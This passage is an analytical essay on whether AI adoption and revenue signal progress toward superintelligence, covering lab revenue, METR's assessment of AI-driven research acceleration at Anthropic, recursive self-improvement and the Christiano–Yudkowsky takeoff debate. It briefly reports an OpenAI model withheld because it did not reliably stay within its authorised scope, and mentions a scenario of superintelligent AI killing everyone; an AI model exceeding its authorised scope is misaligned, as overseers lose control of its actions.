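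Revenue is also weaker evidence of AI's value when it doesn't cover the company's costs. OpenAI's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was −109%, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Some of that spending was for developing future models, but its customers might buy less if prices had to cover all of its costs. Anthropic came close to breaking even, so its revenue is better evidence that AI is worth what it costs to provide.

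### What customers are paying for

Revenue is good evidence that AI is already useful for some demanding work, especially programming. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each accounted for at least $100,000 of Anthropic's revenue over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Businesses can be wrong about what they buy, but so many of them are unlikely to have increased their spending this much for nothing. They also probably expect the benefit to be worth more than they pay, since otherwise they would have little reason to buy.

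Forecasting superintelligence from revenue is much harder, because customers pay for what today's models do. Amodei thinks the existing approach could bring in trillions of dollars a year even if models never learn on the job as people do. If he is right, revenue on that scale would not show that AI had gained this basic human ability.

Low revenue would not show that superintelligence is far away either. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners, within a few years. But he thinks trillions in revenue might follow one or two years later, or possibly five. A system a laboratory kept for its own research would also earn nothing from customers at first.

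Revenue can also help pay for more capable models, but investors have lately supplied more money than customers. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised $81 billion, almost two and a half times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Investors bought the shares because of what they expect AI to earn, so the size of the sale reflects their forecasts and is not independent evidence that those forecasts are right.

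## AI research inside the laboratories

An AI company can use a new model in its own research before selling it. If the model speeds up the research, the next model arrives sooner and can do more of the work on the one after that. People call this loop *recursive self-improvement*. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, points out that some people use the phrase for any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model, and others only for AI that improves itself without human help.

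The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs no users beyond the staff of a few companies, so superintelligence could in principle arrive while most offices still used AI mainly to draft emails. How likely this is depends on how strong the loop is and whether companies can pay for it without many customers.

### The atomic bomb

Within a few years of its first use, the atomic bomb had changed how the great powers planned wars and dealt with each other, without any consumer adoption. The United States began building atomic bombs in earnest in 1942 and dropped two on Japan in August 1945. A forecaster who tracked what households and firms were buying would have had no warning, because the project was secret and the government was its only customer.

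The atomic bomb did not speed up economic growth, and civilian nuclear power spread slowly, as plants went through ordinary construction and regulation. Bombs also don't help anyone design better bombs, so the Manhattan Project had no feedback loop of the kind AI research might have. The American government paid for the whole project, whereas AI companies depend on customers and investors. And physicists could calculate roughly how much uranium a chain reaction needed, but nobody has a comparable theory of how capable an AI system must be to improve itself.

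### Models the public can't use

In 2026 OpenAI had several systems that it withheld from sale or sold only to some customers. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox.

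On 6 October OpenAI also published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors, so the number of manuscripts is not a count of solved problems.

None of these systems had public users at the time, so user statistics could not reflect their capabilities. These systems are weaker evidence of a large hidden lead, because a company chooses what to reveal about a model nobody else can test and has an obvious reason to reveal the successes.

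### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's role in AI research. It rates its AI research tasks on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, AI working with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of this work in February 2026 and about 26% in August, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). None of the work had reached AL5, but AI was at least collaborating on more than 90% of it.

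To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 internal documents and messages and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. A model that rates the work of its own model family may well rate it too highly. A constant bias couldn't produce a rise from 1% to 26%, but a small improvement could if many tasks were already just short of AL4.

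The index measures who does the work, not how much faster research gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller if Claude leads the tasks that matter least. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone expecting slow progress should revise their assumptions once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's count, AI was about halfway to that threshold in August.

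OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurement. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is a model that can do the work of an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

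### Task length

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI systems try the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a system succeeds is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^b}$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs, $H$ is the system's time horizon and $b$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If $b$ is 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon completes 80% of four-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The hours are the person's, and the AI may finish much sooner.

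An AI system that succeeds at a task half the time can be good enough for research when checking the results takes little effort. If failures are independent and easy to spot, five attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time. The system is far less useful if nobody can tell a good result from a bad one without redoing the work.

METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After its January 2026 update, more recent models' time horizons seemed to double every three and a half months, which the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated as about tenfold a year. The best models have since become too capable for the test to measure well. Anthropic reported that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, to be "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

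At that limit, the few tasks a model happens to solve or fail can change its score a lot. The newsletter Understanding AI argued that the apparent acceleration after Claude Opus 4.6 might therefore be a statistical artefact. METR can fix this by adding longer tasks. A deeper problem is that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to verify, whereas a researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking and notice when a result means something unexpected.

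### Has research sped up?

In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic treats a doubling of its pace as a danger threshold. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

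Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR found that from October 2025, Anthropic's models gained points on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a statistical margin of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also gives a wider range of about 1.3 to 3.

Three of the models in this analysis had never been released, and including them makes the acceleration much clearer. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The first of the three unreleased models finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November. At 1.9 times the old pace, a delay of just over three months covers about as much progress as six months did before.

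METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but Rodriguez says they can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that METR called this figure uncertain.

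Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

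Anthropic's statement in August and METR's finding in November are less contradictory than they seem. If AI caused 80% of a 90% increase in the pace of progress, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, still short of a doubling. Anthropic's models also kept improving between August and November. However, METR said that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration already under way. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

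Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already met the threshold. The threshold covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects, provided that AI research automation is a plausible cause. Her reading of that wording seems fair, since METR put its best estimate at a factor of almost two and expected that the pace could rise further. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

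### Why researchers report much larger gains

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Their estimate could be right even though progress is less than twice as fast, if about half of what sets the pace, such as waiting for experiments to finish, has not sped up at all.

The figure of 12 is probably too high. It comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its wording and the difficulty people have in judging such effects. In METR's own survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median self-reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR thought even that might be too high.

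In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. His calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be. If AI takes 200 lines to do what a person did in 100, half of the apparent gain disappears. People also have to review the code, and this has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

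### Can the loop sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without causing self-sustaining acceleration. A company might double its pace of research once and then hold steady, or keep accelerating only because it hires more people and buys more chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask under what conditions AI capabilities would keep accelerating without growth in staff or computing power. Cunningham and one of his co-authors work at METR, so the paper isn't fully independent of METR's other work.

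Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Let $\dot{A}$ be the rate at which researchers improve it, and let $C$ be AI capability. An *elasticity*, written $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$, is the percentage change in $Y$ when $X$ rises by 1%. Efficiency growth keeps accelerating by itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

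The first term measures how past progress affects new discoveries. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The second term measures the feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds further improvements faster. If the two terms add up to less than 1, growth slows unless the company keeps adding people and chips.

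Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the total passes 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has actually made it 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. Their threshold implies that doubling research effort eventually adds about five points. If each point made research 15% more productive, those five points would double research productivity, and the loop would keep going. At 9% a point, the five points would multiply productivity by only about 1.5. The next round would multiply it by 1.3 and the one after that by 1.2, so the loop would fade.

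This calculation is preliminary. The 9% comes from engineers' reported gains, which are unreliable, and the paper finds that it has been rising. The paper also came out in September, before METR published its findings. Employees' self-reported productivity doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and Anthropic's best internal model a few months later. If the newer model scored less than five points higher, the gain would be more than 15% per point. But this estimate would again assume that self-reports are accurate, and it would equate individual productivity with the whole research effort, which also includes the computers that run experiments.

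The need to run experiments could slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. An AI system that suggests ten times as many ideas still has to test them. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that such bottlenecks are structural and won't disappear just because AI writes code faster. METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would take effect within a year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

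AI might also speed up only some parts of the work. If the low-level programs that run on chips are 50% efficient, perfecting them can at most double their speed, so the acceleration would be temporary. Full automation of AI research therefore wouldn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, though the mathematician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. Research could also accelerate a great deal before AI automated all of it.

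### Does the economy have to change first?

If AI gradually becomes more useful on its way to superintelligence, we might expect the economy to change first. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, proposed a test of this in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, about six times as fast as today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, disagreed in an online chat with Christiano in September 2021. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until a superintelligent AI suddenly killed everyone.

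Christiano argues mainly that slightly worse versions of a technology usually come first. Before AI can do all of AI research, it will make human researchers twice as productive, and people will use it for this and much else because it is profitable. Sudden jumps are also easier in neglected fields. Once companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars, the easy improvements are gone and it is hard for a single team to leap ahead.

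Yudkowsky replies that a slightly worse version of a technology may have almost none of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery, but they have made no progress toward reaching the moon. He also expects regulation and inertia to keep capable AI out of most of the economy. People can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour changes little if approval takes years. On this view, the first system powerful enough to overcome those obstacles would also be extremely dangerous.

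Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny difference in design can determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. If each generation of neutrons produces 1.001 times as many in the next, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations. If each produces 0.999 times as many, it shrinks by about the same factor.

The comparison depends on how long a generation takes. In a reactor it takes a small fraction of a second, but a new AI model takes months, so the difference between 0.999 and 1.001 would be barely noticeable for years. In Christiano's own, faster example, AI research doubles its speed after six months, then after another three, and so on, so that its speed would become infinite at the end of a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this can happen only if the time needed to complete the loop quickly approaches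 zero. If a training run takes at least a month, the speed might instead double every month, which is still about a 4,000-fold increase in a year. The sudden change Yudkowsky describes is therefore possible, but crossing a threshold is not enough to produce it.

Events since 2021 support some of what Christiano and Yudkowsky each expected. Coding assistants went from nearly useless to writing most of Anthropic's code through a series of improvements, while AI companies earned tens of billions of dollars and drove up the price of memory chips. This looks like what Christiano expected. But one leading company may have doubled its pace of progress with hardly any effect on national productivity, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

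Christiano's test is also hard to reconcile with forecasts of very short timelines. Suppose world output first doubled in a single year in 2029. His prediction would require it to have already doubled between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. If it grew by about 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would need to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years. Anyone who expects superintelligence to cause such a doubling by 2029 should therefore expect his prediction to fail. He accepted in 2021 that events that fast would prove him wrong.

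Cunningham and colleagues describe another way research efficiency could accelerate without economic growth accelerating too. AI might get much better at "narrow" skills, such as improving algorithms that a computer can test, without getting much better at the "broad" skills most work requires. But a system that was worse than people at most other work would not be superintelligent, so this gap might also prevent the outcome people are trying to forecast.

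If Christiano is right, wide and lucrative deployment should come years before superintelligence, which makes adoption a useful early sign, especially when it reaches demanding work. On Yudkowsky's view, most firms could still be using AI about as lightly as they do now the day before superintelligence arrives. In the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests watching physical technology as well. Outsiders should notice the change earlier if AI must also automate chipmaking and robotics to keep improving, but they might see very little until superintelligence exists if software is enough.

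### From customers back to better models

Customers can strengthen the loop, though it doesn't strictly need them. Adoption's strongest link to capability is revenue, which pays for computing power and attracts investors. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening at individual AI firms and doesn't require faster growth in the wider economy.

In their model, it could even determine whether a loop fades or sustains itself. A 9% gain against a 15% threshold gives the research loop about 0.6 of the strength it needs. The loops that run through revenue, computing power and data would have to supply the other 0.4. Nobody has measured whether they do, and they would act slowly, because companies need years to build data centres and power stations.

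This link doesn't seem to explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Money may still have helped by paying for more experiments. In the short run, customers can slow research down because they use the same chips as researchers. In the spring of 2026, strong demand for Claude Code caused frequent outages and a shortage of computing power at Anthropic, as Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reported.

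Customer use also supplies data and feedback, but this link is probably weaker for AI research itself. A laboratory can generate programming problems, run the answers and train on the ones that work, without any customers. Its staff also use the models all day and notice where they fail. After a very large number of routine requests, such as rewriting emails, another one adds very little.

Feedback from customers should matter more for work that the laboratories don't do themselves and a computer can't easily check, such as treating patients or negotiating contracts. A superintelligent system would have to be good at this work too. If models can learn it only by doing it for real clients, slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would delay superintelligence as well as its effects. Slow adoption would not delay superintelligence itself if skill at research carries over to everything else.
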